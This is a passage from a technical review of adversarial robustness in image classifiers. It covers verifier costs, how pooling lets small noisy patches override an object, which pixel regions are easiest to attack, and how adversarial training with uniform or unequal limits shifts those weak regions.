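The number of cases a verifier has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, because each may be on or off. Researchers therefore set a time limit for each query. If a query times out, the safe choice is to keep the pixel fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva show that the final set of fixed pixels is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

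Such a set can be nearly useless for finding weak regions. De Palma and colleagues tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs on MNIST, with a limit of 0.25 and up to 60 seconds per query. After about four hours per image, an average of 452 pixels were still fixed, and the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them. The set proves that the other 332 pixels are safe together, but not that any of the 452 matter.

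The method sorts the pixels into three groups: proven safe, counterexample found, and unknown. When a query times out, the pixel goes into the unknown group but remains free to change in later queries. This gives the attacker more pixels to work with, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, the method found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 unknown, in a little over an hour per image. For one digit, the pixels with counterexamples outlined a readable change into another digit.

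These counterexamples are weaker evidence than those for a truly minimal set, because they may depend on changes to the unknown pixels. If the unknown pixels stayed fixed, changing a pixel that has a counterexample might not change the answer.

The time needed rises steeply with the size of the network, even with the faster algorithm that De Palma and colleagues developed. These are their averages for MNIST:

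| ReLUs in the network | Limit per pixel | Pixels not proven safe | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of network size, because the limits differ and the last two rows use the three-group method. The last row is an average over only three images. Both larger networks had special training that makes proofs easier, and ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to prove results about.

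Marques-Silva argues that problems intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice, citing programs that solve logic problems with millions of variables. The timeouts suggest that finding minimal sufficient sets for neural networks is often still intractable in practice.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional sets, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

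The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It calculates ranges for the network's scores, and if these are too wide for a proof, it splits the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLUs are on or off. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second.

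The largest image classifier in the problems was VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs. Its 18 problems ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel value to allowing changes to all 150,528. The vision transformers were much smaller, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their problems allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

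Many of the problems behind the 94% have nothing to do with images, and the organisers of some sets removed the easy cases, so the figure doesn't measure success on typical images. A test of six convolutional networks, trained in a way meant to make proofs easier, is a better guide. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, or 5%, and on 14% for the worst network. Each query covered one whole image. Finding a minimal sufficient set for a digit can take 784 queries, and if 5% of those timed out, the timeouts alone would take about 11 hours.

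Even a completed proof depends on the software being correct. In 2026, the winning tool had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool had 94. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with rounded numbers, so an image extremely close to the boundary can get different answers on different software. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

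Finding weak regions, however, does not require minimal sets. One query is enough to test whether a block is safe at a given limit. Seven queries, each halving the range of possible limits, would find the smallest L-infinity limit at which the block can change the answer, to within 0.01. A digit has sixteen blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, so measuring all of them would take 112 queries. Testing every pair of blocks at one limit would take another 120 and would reveal blocks that are dangerous only in combination.

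## Edges, texture and the way a network pools local evidence

Two networks that choose between the same classes can have different weak regions on the same image because they combine evidence from across the image differently. Many networks in effect score small parts of the image separately and average the results. An attacker can change that average by shifting many local scores a little or a few of them a lot, so a patch of noise in a corner can outweigh an object it doesn't touch.

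### An average of local scores

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of numbers describing that part of the image. The network averages the 49 lists, a step called global average pooling, and a final linear layer converts the average into class scores. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, these two steps can happen in either order. If the final layer scores each cell first, the average of the local scores is exactly the image's score:

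*z* = (1/*N*) Σ *z*ᵤ, summed over the *N* cells

Here *z*ᵤ is the list of class scores for cell *u*. The score gap for the image is therefore the average of the local score gaps. If the correct class leads a rival by 4 in each of the 49 cells, its total lead is 196. An attacker can remove that lead by reducing it by 4 in every cell, or by 49 in each of four cells.

Karjauv used the local scores to follow an attack in which projected gradient descent changed a photograph over 20 steps until the network classified it as a sombrero. In this one example, particular cells switched to "sombrero", and the attack succeeded once enough had switched to outweigh the others. The number of cells alone doesn't determine the result, because one cell with a very high score can outweigh many with low ones.

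In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured how patches covering 3% of the pixels affected local answers in ResNet-50. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Wrong local answers before the attack | Wrong local answers after the attack | Images misclassified after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
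| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, nearly 44% of the local answers were still correct after the attack, yet the network misclassified almost every image. Xiang and colleagues found that the patches produced extremely high local scores for the wrong class, and these dominated the average.

### How far a patch reaches

A patch can affect a cell only if it overlaps the cell's receptive field, the part of the image that influences that cell. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a limit on the number of cells affected, which for a square patch applies along each side of the grid:

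⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

Here *p* is the patch width, *r* the receptive field width and *s* the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 3% of a 224-pixel photograph is about 39 pixels wide. If the fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, the patch reaches at most 7 cells along each side, or 49 of 676. In ResNet-50, the fields are 483 pixels wide, larger than the photograph, so a patch anywhere can reach all 49 of the network's cells.

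Xiang and colleagues note that the centre of a receptive field influences its cell far more than the edges do. This fits the finding that ResNets are weakest in the middle of the frame.

With receptive fields this large, the local scores aren't independent. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network whose local scores are much closer to independent. It scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels and averages the scores, ignoring how the patches are arranged. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Most of the evidence came from around the shapes of objects and little from the background, but the network often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers holding it, because many photographs show anglers with their catch. The fingers could be a weak region in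 such a photograph.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also add up local evidence by blanking out separate image patches, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches don't interact, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. They nearly did for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks. The effects of attacking distant regions should therefore roughly add up in VGG-16, while in the deeper networks the effect of attacking one region depends more on the rest of the image.

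Transformers spread evidence further because their tiles exchange information before the averaging. Karjauv found that Swin, a transformer, gave the correct class in at least one background cell for 89% of ImageNet photographs. Covering the object reduced this to 36%, which means that much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 35% to 29%. These results are consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT is evenly weak across the image.

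### Averages and maximums

Some networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values instead of their average. Raising the average of *k* values by 1 takes an L2 change of √*k*, spread evenly over them, while raising the maximum by 1 takes an L2 change of only 1, applied to the largest value. Under L-infinity, the required change is 1 in both cases. Max pooling can therefore concentrate the weakness in one place, while small changes to the other values have no effect. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) makes a similar point about transformers, where max pooling can amplify a perturbation or discard it, depending on where it falls.

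In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) compared max and average pooling in an early layer of ResNet-50, using random noise. Average pooling gave higher accuracy on all five datasets, but the gain ranged from large for aircraft (27.3% to 43.1%) to small for birds (26.1% to 26.8%). Averaging works well against random noise because independent errors partly cancel, but an attacker can prevent this by pushing every value in the same direction.

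### Noise in the corner

Pooling helps explain an older result that seems odd if a classifier has to rely on the object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a 42 by 42 pixel square with visible noise in 299 by 299 pixel photographs. The square covered 2% of the image and was near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. The classifier, Inception v3, also averages a final grid.

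They first made noise for one image and one position, and let its values go beyond the range of real pixels. The network gave the chosen wrong class in 91% of cases and some wrong class in 98%. They then made reusable squares for 14 target classes and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs:

| Values allowed in the noise | Network gave the target class | Network gave any wrong class |
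|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 89% | 100% |
| Valid pixel values only | 74.1% | 78.9% |

According to the pooling explanation, the noise produced such high scores for the target class in the cells it reached that the average changed, even though the object and most of the evidence for it were still there. The lower success rate with valid pixels fits this explanation, because limiting pixel values also limits how extreme the local scores can become. However, Karmon and colleagues did not measure local scores, and Karjauv's sombrero attack could alter the whole photograph, so nobody has directly confirmed the explanation for this experiment.

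An average gives every cell the same weight, so evidence for the target should count wherever it appears. Two further results support this. Karmon and colleagues moved the reusable squares with unlimited pixel values across whole photographs, and at 97% of positions the network no longer gave the original class. In PatchMap, aiming a patch at the object raised its success rate by only a few percentage points.

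The choice of target class also mattered. Squares with valid pixel values made the network label 98% of banana photographs "baseball" but only 6% "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive overall structure, such as volcanoes, are harder targets than classes with distinctive local detail. A small square can fit a convincing piece of a baseball, but probably not a whole volcano.

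Pooling does not explain everything. When Karmon and colleagues took noise made for one position and shifted it by a single pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. Convolutional networks often skip pixels between layers, so the shifted noise may have lined up with different weights. The reusable squares avoided this problem because they were trained at many positions.

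It can also be hard to find the cause of the error afterwards. Karmon and colleagues followed the gradient to restore the original class and recorded which pixels changed. Many of the changes were outside the noisy area, and in some images the noise hardly changed. This makes sense if the network averages local evidence, since strengthening the evidence for the object can restore the answer just as well as weakening the noise.

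Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used maps of the areas that contributed most to the network's answer to look for their own patches. In about 70% of altered images, the area with the highest value did not overlap the patch. The patches covered 14% of the image, so a randomly chosen point would miss them 86% of the time. The maps were therefore better than chance, but not good enough to locate an attack reliably.

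### Ink, background and edges in digits

In digits, the type of pixel that is easiest to disrupt also depends on the network. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, randomly altered ink pixels, background pixels or edge pixels in MNIST images. They counted a pixel as an edge pixel if it was on the opposite side of mid-grey from one of its eight neighbours. These were the accuracies after 100 changes:

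| Network | Ink | Background | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.0% | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 74.1% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 75.4% | 46.0% | 57.2% |
| Fully connected | 68.3% | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Changes to edges did the most damage in three of the four convolutional networks and the least in the fully connected one. A possible reason is that convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere, and ragged edges disrupt the local patterns these filters detect. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, and training may give small weights to pixels at the edges of strokes because those edges vary a lot between writers. But the fourth convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1, was most vulnerable to changes in the background, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

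The order also changes with the amount of noise. For ResNet-50V2, edge changes were the most harmful type at 100 changes but the least harmful at 200. Accuracy at 200 was 56.3% for edge changes, 55.9% for background and 48.9% for ink. For VGG-19, the weakest type shifted from edges to background.

The three types of change also overlap, since every edge pixel is either ink or background. Cheng and Hu counted any pixel with brightness *b* above 0 as ink and changed its brightness to (255 − *b*)/2. This turns a fully white pixel black but brightens a faint pixel from 10 to 122, so some changes meant to remove ink added it.

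Because these changes were random, the table doesn't give the smallest change that would fool each network. A hundred changes is a lot for a digit with perhaps 140 clearly inked pixels, and some altered digits may have been hard for people to read. Carefully chosen changes lower accuracy much more. Cheng and Hu compared their noise with DeepFool, which typically altered at least 200 pixels and left a similar network with 13% accuracy. After 200 random changes, ResNet-50 still had 40% to 51% accuracy, depending on the type of pixel.

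### Inside and outside the outline

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compares the parts of a photograph's perturbation that fall inside and outside the object's outline. The paper calls the inside part the "contour", but it covers the whole area of the object, so the comparison doesn't show whether edges are especially easy to attack.

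Researchers attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using 270 networks and ten noisy copies of each photograph, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but the average often looked like a negative of the object. People who saw only the averaged perturbation and chose from 20 classes named the object correctly 80.7% of the time. Adding such a perturbation to the photograph lowers the contrast of the object's main features.

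Menn and colleagues then split the averaged perturbations into an object part and a background part, and set every pixel change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested both parts on four networks that they had not used to make the averages. The object part lowered mean accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the background part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The object part had the larger effect even though the objects covered about 45% of the image.

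Without the noisy copies, making the changes five times as large lowered accuracy to 11.3% for the object part of the attack, while accuracy for the background part levelled off above 60%. Yet LaVAN fooled a network with changes in the corner of the image. These results are compatible because Menn and colleagues took the background part from an attack on the whole photograph and did not optimise it to work alone. Averaging over 270 networks also keeps what they have in common, which is likely to be the object, and cancels weaknesses specific to one network. An attack optimised for the background alone, against a single network, could therefore do much better.

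### What the background contributes

A background can affect robustness even if the attacker doesn't target it specifically, because it contributes its own evidence to the scores. Tian and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 cats by how confidently the network recognised them under attack and found that the most robust ones had pure white backgrounds. This gave them the idea of giving cats white backgrounds, which made them harder to attack.

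The new backgrounds also changed the wrong answers. The network classified fewer of the attacked cats as other animals, but the number classified as aeroplanes rose from 34 to 76, and as trucks from 33 to 50. White may count as evidence for an aeroplane because many aeroplane photographs have a pale, empty sky. So the new backgrounds weakened the evidence for some wrong classes and strengthened it for others.

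A white background also limits the attacker, because a fully white pixel can only get darker. Some of the improvement may come from this limit and not from the missing scenery. Grey backgrounds would be a useful comparison, since grey pixels can get lighter or darker.

### Small objects and weak texture

If a network averages local evidence, a small object should be easier to outweigh than a large one, because it fills fewer cells. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) found that photographs with smaller objects and weaker texture are easier to attack. It combines the two properties in one score, which adds up how sharply brightness changes at each pixel inside the object and divides the total by the size of the whole image. An object with an average texture of 0.4 that fills 10% of the image scores 0.04, the same as one with an average texture of 0.1 that fills 40%.

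Liang and colleagues explain that such images contain less information about the correct class and so lie closer to the decision boundary. Their score compares whole photographs, so it doesn't show whether a smooth part of an object is easier to attack than a textured part of the same object.

Karjauv found signs of the same dilution in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but for 38.9% of them, at least one of its 49 cells gave the correct class. Some of those cells were probably right by luck, with 49 chances per photograph. Others may have contained good evidence that the rest of the image outweighed.

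### Changes that are hard to see

An attacker who wants to avoid notice must also consider how visible the change is. Dutta and Zhang, drawing on earlier studies of vision, explain that people notice changes less in busy texture than along edges. One way to estimate visibility is to multiply the size of each pixel's change by a weight for how easily people notice changes there, then add up the results.

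Weighting changes by visibility can reverse which of two regions needs the smaller change. Suppose an attack needs to change 100 pixels by 0.05 each in a smooth sky, or 100 pixels by 0.1 each in an animal's fur. The sky needs the smaller change under both L2 and L-infinity, and the two are equal under L0. But if the visibility weight is 4 for the sky and 1 for the fur, the weighted total is 20 for the sky and 10 for the fur. Dutta and Zhang also note that people often notice changes most easily in the regions a network relies on most, although a smaller change may be enough there.

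In one study, 28 people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of images, one altered and one clean. They could also answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs when the attack took visibility into account, compared with 94.5% for an attack that only limited the change to each pixel. The first attack had no such limit, so the size of the largest change was a poor guide to what people noticed. However, it chose both the location and the colours of its changes to make them less visible, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from location.

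To explain a classifier's answer, the method in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) counts changed pixels but favours those on or near an edge. This preference fades with distance from the edge and encourages smooth changes along the outlines of shapes instead of scattered noise. Because the method already favours edges, finding many changes there would not show that the classifier is weakest at edges.

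## How robust training moves the weak regions

Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore pixels whose evidence an attacker could easily outweigh. The regions that remain easy to attack are then mostly those where the classes differ strongly, such as the bar of a 7. But if training allows changes large enough to turn one digit into another, the classifier learns to ignore those differences too, and it keeps the original label even when people see a different digit.

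### Two pixels under attack

Suppose a linear classifier trains on images in which an attacker may change every pixel by up to *ε*. For each pixel with weight *w*, the worst such attack lowers the score gap by *ε*|*w*|. If the two classes differ by *d* in average ink at that pixel, the pixel adds |*w*|*d*/2 to the score gap of an average image, because the boundary lies midway between the classes. The pixel therefore helps only if *d* is more than 2*ε*.

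The earlier example had a stroke pixel, where the classes differ by 0.6, and a nearly blank pixel, where they differ by 0.02 but which got the larger weight because it hardly varies. For normally distributed pixels with variance *σ*², the linear classifier with the fewest errors under attack gives each pixel a weight of (*d* − 2*ε*)/*σ*², or zero if *d* is less than 2*ε*. Take an image with 49 pixels of each kind, all with the average ink for its class, and ignore the limits on pixel values:

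| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a stroke pixel | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Weight of a blank pixel | 8 | 0 |
| Score gap | 59.0 | 36.8 |
| L-infinity cost, stroke block | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| L-infinity cost, blank block | 0.15 | Infinite |
| L-infinity cost, both blocks | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The whole image becomes three times as hard to attack, but the stroke block becomes slightly easier, because the blank pixels no longer add anything to the score gap. The weakest region moves from the background to the stroke. This fits the clean bounding maps of the network that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained to tell 1 from 7.

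Ignoring the blank pixels also reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. If *ε* rises to 0.3, the stroke pixels lose their weight as well, so this classifier has no pixels left to base its prediction on.

### Fewer pixels with any influence

Something similar happens in neural networks. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied two-class networks with one hidden layer. They proved that as the data and the network grow and the perturbation limit shrinks towards zero, adversarial training selects from among the most accurate classifiers. The selected classifier has the smallest total when the average L1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the absolute values) is added to a measure of its complexity.

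An L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of each pixel's weight, so weights that bring little benefit fall to exactly zero. A squared penalty is almost zero for a small weight and tends to leave it in place.

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training and compares only equally accurate classifiers, so it doesn't cover the sacrifice of accuracy in the two-pixel example. In experiments with ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradient and left more pixels with almost no influence. Neither training against L2 attacks nor weight decay made the gradient sparser by the measure that Lunk and colleagues used. The attack used in training therefore affects how many pixels stay sensitive, as well as how sensitive they are.

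The remaining pixels also seem to be fairly stable. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training often makes gradient maps change less when someone adds noise to the image, although the maps can change more relative to changes in the network's output.

A sparse gradient could still fall on pixels that mean nothing to a person, and in 2018 there was good evidence that it did.

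### What was wrong with the best digit classifier of 2018

At that time, researchers considered only one defence effective, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Their MNIST network kept about 88% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran many different attacks on it and on several other classifiers, and kept the smallest successful change for each digit. These are the medians:

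| Classifier | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| The same type, with each pixel rounded to black or white | 11 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| One generator per digit | 22 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| One generator per digit, with rounding | 36 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

Adversarial training made the network about four times as hard to attack under L-infinity, but rounding the pixels gave the same median robustness. Adversarial training helped only a little under L2, and under L0 it left the network weaker than an ordinary one. The training attacks never changed a pixel by more than 0.3, so the training did nothing to limit how strongly the network's output responded to larger changes. Such a network can appear robust across the whole image under L-infinity and still be vulnerable to changes in a region of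 four pixels.

The network also classified images of pure noise as digits with high confidence. The perturbations that fooled it were clearly visible, but Schott and colleagues saw little meaning in them.

### Comparing an image with a generator for each digit

Their own classifier has a separate generator for each digit. Each generator is a network that turns a short list of settings into an image of its digit. To classify an image, the classifier searches each generator's settings for the closest match. It tries 8,000 random lists of settings, then improves the best of them in 50 small steps. A digit scores higher if its best match is closer to the image and uses more typical settings. If no generator produces a good match, the classifier gives all ten digits similar probabilities, which is why it isn't confident about noise.

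Such scores can change only gradually. Ignoring the penalty for unusual settings, suppose a 4 is 2 away from the best generated 4 and 6 away from the best generated 9. A perturbation of length *r* can increase the first distance to at most 2 + *r* and reduce the second to at least 6 − *r*, so no L2 change smaller than 2 can make the 9 match better. With the full calculation, Schott and colleagues guaranteed a minimum change that averaged 0.69 on real digits. The median attack needed a change of 2.3, and the true minimum for a typical digit probably lies between the two.

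This design also determines where the weak regions are. Near the original image, the gradient of the score gap between 4 and 9 is proportional to the best generated 4 minus the best generated 9, so a pixel matters more where these two images differ more. The gradient is zero in a corner that is blank in both images and large in the top opening. The nearest-average classifier has the same property, but here the comparison uses a 4 and a 9 that fit the slant and thickness of this digit.

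Schott and colleagues argue that successful attacks on their classifier move a digit towards the boundary a person would see between classes. Their evidence is a set of pictures chosen at random from different ranges of perturbation size. Many of the altered digits do look like something between two classes, but nobody tested whether other people see them that way. The search through settings makes gradients hard to calculate, which may have hidden weaknesses from the attacks. The method also did poorly on photographs, with 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary test.

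### When people see a new digit and the network does not

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) had 40 people label altered digits in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues later extended this experiment.

The sparse alterations used groups of pixels copied from the most similar training image of another digit. In one example, an 8 and its closest 3 differed in three groups of pixels. Changing one group was enough to turn the 8 into a 3, while changing the other two made no difference to which digit a person would read.

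For L-infinity, Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel towards another digit, such as from a 1 towards a 7, by up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.3, this changed people's answer for 21 of 100 digits, and with a limit of 0.4, for 37. When one of them altered 50 digits by hand, people's answer changed for 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The jump is probably due to contrast. At 0.3, an attacker can draw a new stroke at 0.3 and fade an old one to 0.7, but at 0.4 the values are 0.4 and 0.6, which are nearly the same grey.

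The 55% success rate for the sparse alterations is uncertain, because Jacobsen and colleagues also report that at least 70% of readers agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 digits. Only 48 fits the other counts at that threshold, since readers agreed on the old label for 34 digits and reached no agreement on 18. The 55 may be the number of digits for which the most common answer changed.

Tramèr and colleagues then took the digits that people had relabelled and measured how often each classifier gave the new label:

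| Classifier | Sparse changes | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| One generator per digit | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| One generator per digit, with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network did best in every column. The classifiers of Schott and colleagues also failed here, although their mistakes were supposed to look sensible to people. The reason is easy to see with rounding, which erases a new stroke with 0.4 ink.

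The middle column is weak evidence by itself because it includes only 21 images, and the undefended network's 33% is seven of them. In the 2019 experiment, the undefended network scored 0% on these images, no better than the robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the case by training a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. The network with a mathematical guarantee at 0.4 has the same problem. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, it kept the original label for 96 but agreed with people on only 63.

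Such a network can still score well on the MNIST test set because few of the set's digits lie between two classes. The set also contains clues that survive large perturbations but don't define a digit. For example, the number of pixels that are more than half inked is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, their networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still agreed less often than an undefended network.

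### Why one limit cannot fit every region

How much an image must change before people see another digit depends on where the change is. In an earlier example, closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 took an L2 change of 1.8. A smudge in the corner doesn't make the 4 a 9, even at twice that size. If training uses an L2 limit of 2, the network must call the closed 4 a 4, even though people see a 9. If the limit is 1, training doesn't cover a smudge of size 1.8, and the network may get the smudged 4 wrong.

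The threshold also varies from image to image. A 4 whose top is almost closed needs only one or two more pixels of ink to become a 9. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

A better measure of size would solve this if it always put images that people label alike closer together than images they label differently. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could label each new image by its nearest labelled example. Practical rules for setting the limit in each region can therefore only approximate what people see.

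### Training with unequal limits

Uniform limits are also expensive. In *SORA* (2026), a fast form of adversarial training produced CIFAR-10 networks with these accuracies:

| Limit per pixel | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Fast methods aim to save computation, so robust training can achieve better figures than these. Still, they show why researchers want to avoid large limits where they aren't needed.

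*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual limit ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* with ‖Ω*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, where Ω is a table of weights. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, each input value gets its own limit, and a weight of 2 halves it. Entries off the diagonal can account for values that tend to vary together. The paper tests this on malware, credit applications and spam, not on images. Under one attack that altered malicious PDF files, the classifier trained with non-uniform limits still caught 92.9% of them, compared with 87.4% for uniform limits, and was slightly more accurate on unaltered files.

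Their rules for choosing the weights would not suit digits so well. One gives larger limits to values that are more closely related to the correct answer, which for a 4 would include those in the top opening. Another adjusts the limits for how much each value normally varies. For the two invented pixels, that would make the limit eight times as large on the stroke as in the blank area, although people tolerate a smudge in the background more than a new stroke.

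Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, varied the limit on pixel changes across each image during training. They first trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 6/255 in one quarter of the image and 12/255 in the rest. Moving the low-limit quarter from the bottom right to the top left raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0% on unaltered images and from 46.8% to 47.7% under attack. They trained only one network for each layout, so some of this difference could be chance.

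In their main method, the network's own map of important areas sets the limits. Important areas keep a limit of 8/255, and the rest get 7/255. In the tests, the attacker could change every pixel by 8/255:

| Images | Unaltered: uniform → unequal limits | Under attack: uniform → unequal limits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% → 83.4% | 41.6% → 41.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.1% → 93.1% | 45.5% → 45.7% |
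| TinyImageNet | 43.5% → 44.9% | 10.5% → 10.8% |

Accuracy under attack hardly changed. The gain on unaltered images may come partly from weaker training attacks, regardless of which pixels have the lower limit. Lowering the limit on the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how much the location matters.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, did the reverse. Their training attacks leave the important pixels alone and change only the others, so that the network can keep using fragile but informative details of the object. They compared both methods with uniform limits on CIFAR-10, again with test attacks of 8/255 on every pixel:

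| Network | Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Uniform limits | 74.4% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Lower limit on unimportant pixels | 80.0% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-18 | No change to important pixels | 82.3% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | Uniform limits | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet-34 | Lower limit on unimportant pixels | 78.5% | 33.8% |
| WideResNet-34 | No change to important pixels | 86.1% | 36.5% |

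Two opposite methods both beat uniform limits on ResNet-18, which seems odd. In the two-pixel example, any limit above 0.01 on the blank pixels removes their weight, so both methods may have removed the weak background, whatever they did to the stroke. The baseline may also have been poor. Zhang and colleagues reached 41.6% under attack with uniform limits on the same type of network, well above all three ResNet-18 results here. On the larger network, uniform limits were clearly better under attack.

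All these test attacks could change the whole image, so the results don't show whether unequal limits moved the weak regions. Redgrave and Czajka came closer to testing this with bird photographs, comparing two ways of choosing the protected pixels. With outlines that people had drawn around the birds, a ResNet-50 was 52.3% accurate on unaltered images and 5.0% accurate under attack. With automatic maps, which sometimes included background objects such as a hummingbird feeder, the figures were 57.2% and 1.6%. Leaving these background clues out of the training attacks may have made the network more accurate on unaltered photographs but also given attackers another place to change its answer.
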